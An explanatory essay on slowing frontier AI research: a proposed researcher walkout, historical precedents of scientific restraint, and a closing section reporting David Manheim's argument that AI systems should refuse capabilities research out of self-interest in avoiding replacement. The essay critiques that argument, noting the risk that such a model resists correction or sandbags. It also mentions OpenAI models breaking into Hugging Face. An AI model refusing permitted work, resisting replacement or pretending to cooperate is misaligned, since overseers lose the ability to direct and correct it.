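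He thinks the strongest argument for continuing quickly is defence, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect themselves against dangerous AI. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day, OpenAI reported using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August.

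The essay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will slow down much, even though the company had already paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki has far more say over OpenAI's pace than most of the people who signed with him. Anthropic and Google would learn more from an offer to slow down by a stated amount if they did the same than they would from a hope that slowdowns become common.

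### A conditional walkout

In May 2026, a LessWrong forum member proposed a pledge much closer to the conditional promise in the game. Researchers at frontier AI companies would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if enough of their peers made the same pledge. The proposal doesn't specify K or how many researchers must sign, and it would begin with a survey of what might persuade researchers to act.

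Walking away could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, openly breaking company policy, or coming to work but agreeing to do only safety research. A website would show how many people at each company had pledged, using labels such as "Org A" instead of company names. The proposer hoped that even an incomplete list would impress governments more than an open letter, because it would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

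Keeping the list of participants anonymous makes the walkout safer for them but harder to trust. The organisers would have to confirm that each person works at an AI company, probably through a work email address, and the proposer knew of no way to do this without risk. If the list also hides the companies' names, a researcher at Anthropic can't check whether it includes enough people at OpenAI. Anonymity would end once the walkout began, because managers would see who had stopped working.

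Many researchers could lose their jobs, and some could lose the right to stay in the country. By one estimate, about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the US were educated abroad. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed.

The proposer wanted to include staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as at five American companies. Chinese researchers might face closer government scrutiny and punishments worse than losing a job, and they have fewer examples of such protests to follow. If the organisers left them out, some Western researchers might refuse to join for fear that China would take the lead. Distrust among American companies creates a similar problem. A commenter estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt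 would need the support of staff at Elon Musk's xAI.

This kind of threat has worked before. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within days. But nearly everyone had signed, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and their demand served their own interests. A walkout over AI risk would have none of these advantages at first.

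Researchers may also be running out of time to act together. Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose leverage, and the walkout's proposer conceded that researchers may not be able to have a major impact for much longer. In Tadepalli's model, progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55. On that assumption, if people did all the work, a six-month walkout by a fifth of them would delay progress by about three weeks. If agents already do 3.1 days of equally useful work for each human day, and carry on without the missing staff, the delay would be only about five days.

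That probably understates researchers' power, because agents still need direction. Fortune reports that OpenAI found more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed had required at least one human intervention. A walkout by the people who choose and supervise the experiments could therefore do more than you would expect from the numbers. Even so, most of its effect would probably come from how governments and the public responded, which researchers can't control.

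### Three precedents

Scientists have tried collective restraint before, with mixed results. In February 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that if splitting uranium released extra neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Several American physicists delayed their papers, some reluctantly. Joliot-Curie's team decided that secrecy would not work. They published in March that the neutrons existed, and in April they estimated how many there were. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

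Szilard needed everyone who could do the experiment to agree, so his plan failed when Joliot-Curie refused. Joliot-Curie had good reason to expect that someone else would publish, and he would have lost credit for an important discovery by waiting. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back. The journals recorded when each paper had arrived, so its authors kept their claim to have been first. Researchers therefore had much less to lose by waiting, and the war gave them a reason to wait. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

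Biologists had more success with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of human gut bacteria. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the dangers. As far as anyone knows, every researcher complied. The meeting, held at Asilomar in California the following February, replaced the pause with rules requiring stricter precautions for riskier work.

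Berg and his colleagues asked for much less than Szilard had. Their pause covered a few kinds of experiment and had an obvious end, so most laboratories lost only months of work. The scientists who asked for it were leaders in the technique and would have to pause their own experiments. Hardly any companies were involved. Most of the researchers worked at universities or public institutes, so funders could later make following the rules a condition of grants. Many of the feared dangers never appeared, and regulators relaxed the rules. Asilomar is therefore stronger evidence that scientists can pause than that pausing prevented a disaster.

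The halt on mirror life, which inspired the proposed walkout, is more recent. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that doing so was safe, and that funders not support attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

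This halt has been comparatively easy to keep because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, which the paper estimated was at least ten years away. Researchers could still study mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, so they gave up little of immediate value. The agreement has not yet been tested by someone who can build the organism and expects to profit from it.

Frontier AI companies are in a position more like Szilard's, because rivals distrust one another and whoever continues stands to gain a large reward. They also employ thousands of researchers, while Szilard had to persuade only a few laboratories. The fog researcher's position is closer to Berg's, because her field has a few university groups that know one another and depend on the same funders. She could ask the other four groups to put off work on general training procedures for six months while someone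 tests how far they spread. Everyone would still be free to improve pedestrian detectors. A journal or conference could help by recording the date of a withheld result, as the physics journals did.

### Should AI systems refuse too?

An agreement among people will cover a shrinking share of the research if AI systems do more and more of it. David Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that the systems should decline to help. He addresses the argument largely to future AI systems, in case they are more willing than people to listen to reason.

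Manheim first appeals to AI systems' self-interest. If a model helps build a more capable successor, its developer will probably discard the model once the successor is ready. The model can't count on the successor to share its goals, because the developer will try to give each generation whatever goals suit the developer, and will probably fail. An uncontrolled race could also end badly for both AI systems and people. He concludes that until developers have solved alignment much more reliably, AI systems should refuse any research that does not mainly serve safety.

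AI systems might act together more easily than people do. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if the model's training led it to refuse, most of the copies would probably refuse at the same time. In the threshold game, that would be like many players making a single choice.

Manheim acknowledges the most practical objection, that a company can retrain a model until it complies or punish it for refusing. He also concedes that AI systems may fail to coordinate for the same reasons people do. A more serious problem is that he appeals to a model's interest in its own survival. Safety researchers worry about systems that resist replacement, and a model that refused research to avoid being replaced might also resist a correction that made it safer, or pretend to cooperate and do the work badly.

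Developers could avoid this danger by training models to decline capabilities research, much as they train them to decline requests for help with weapons. The refusal would then be the developer's policy and would not depend on the model's wish to survive. But a company whose agents refused such work would fall behind one whose agents did it, so the companies would first have to agree to train their models this way.
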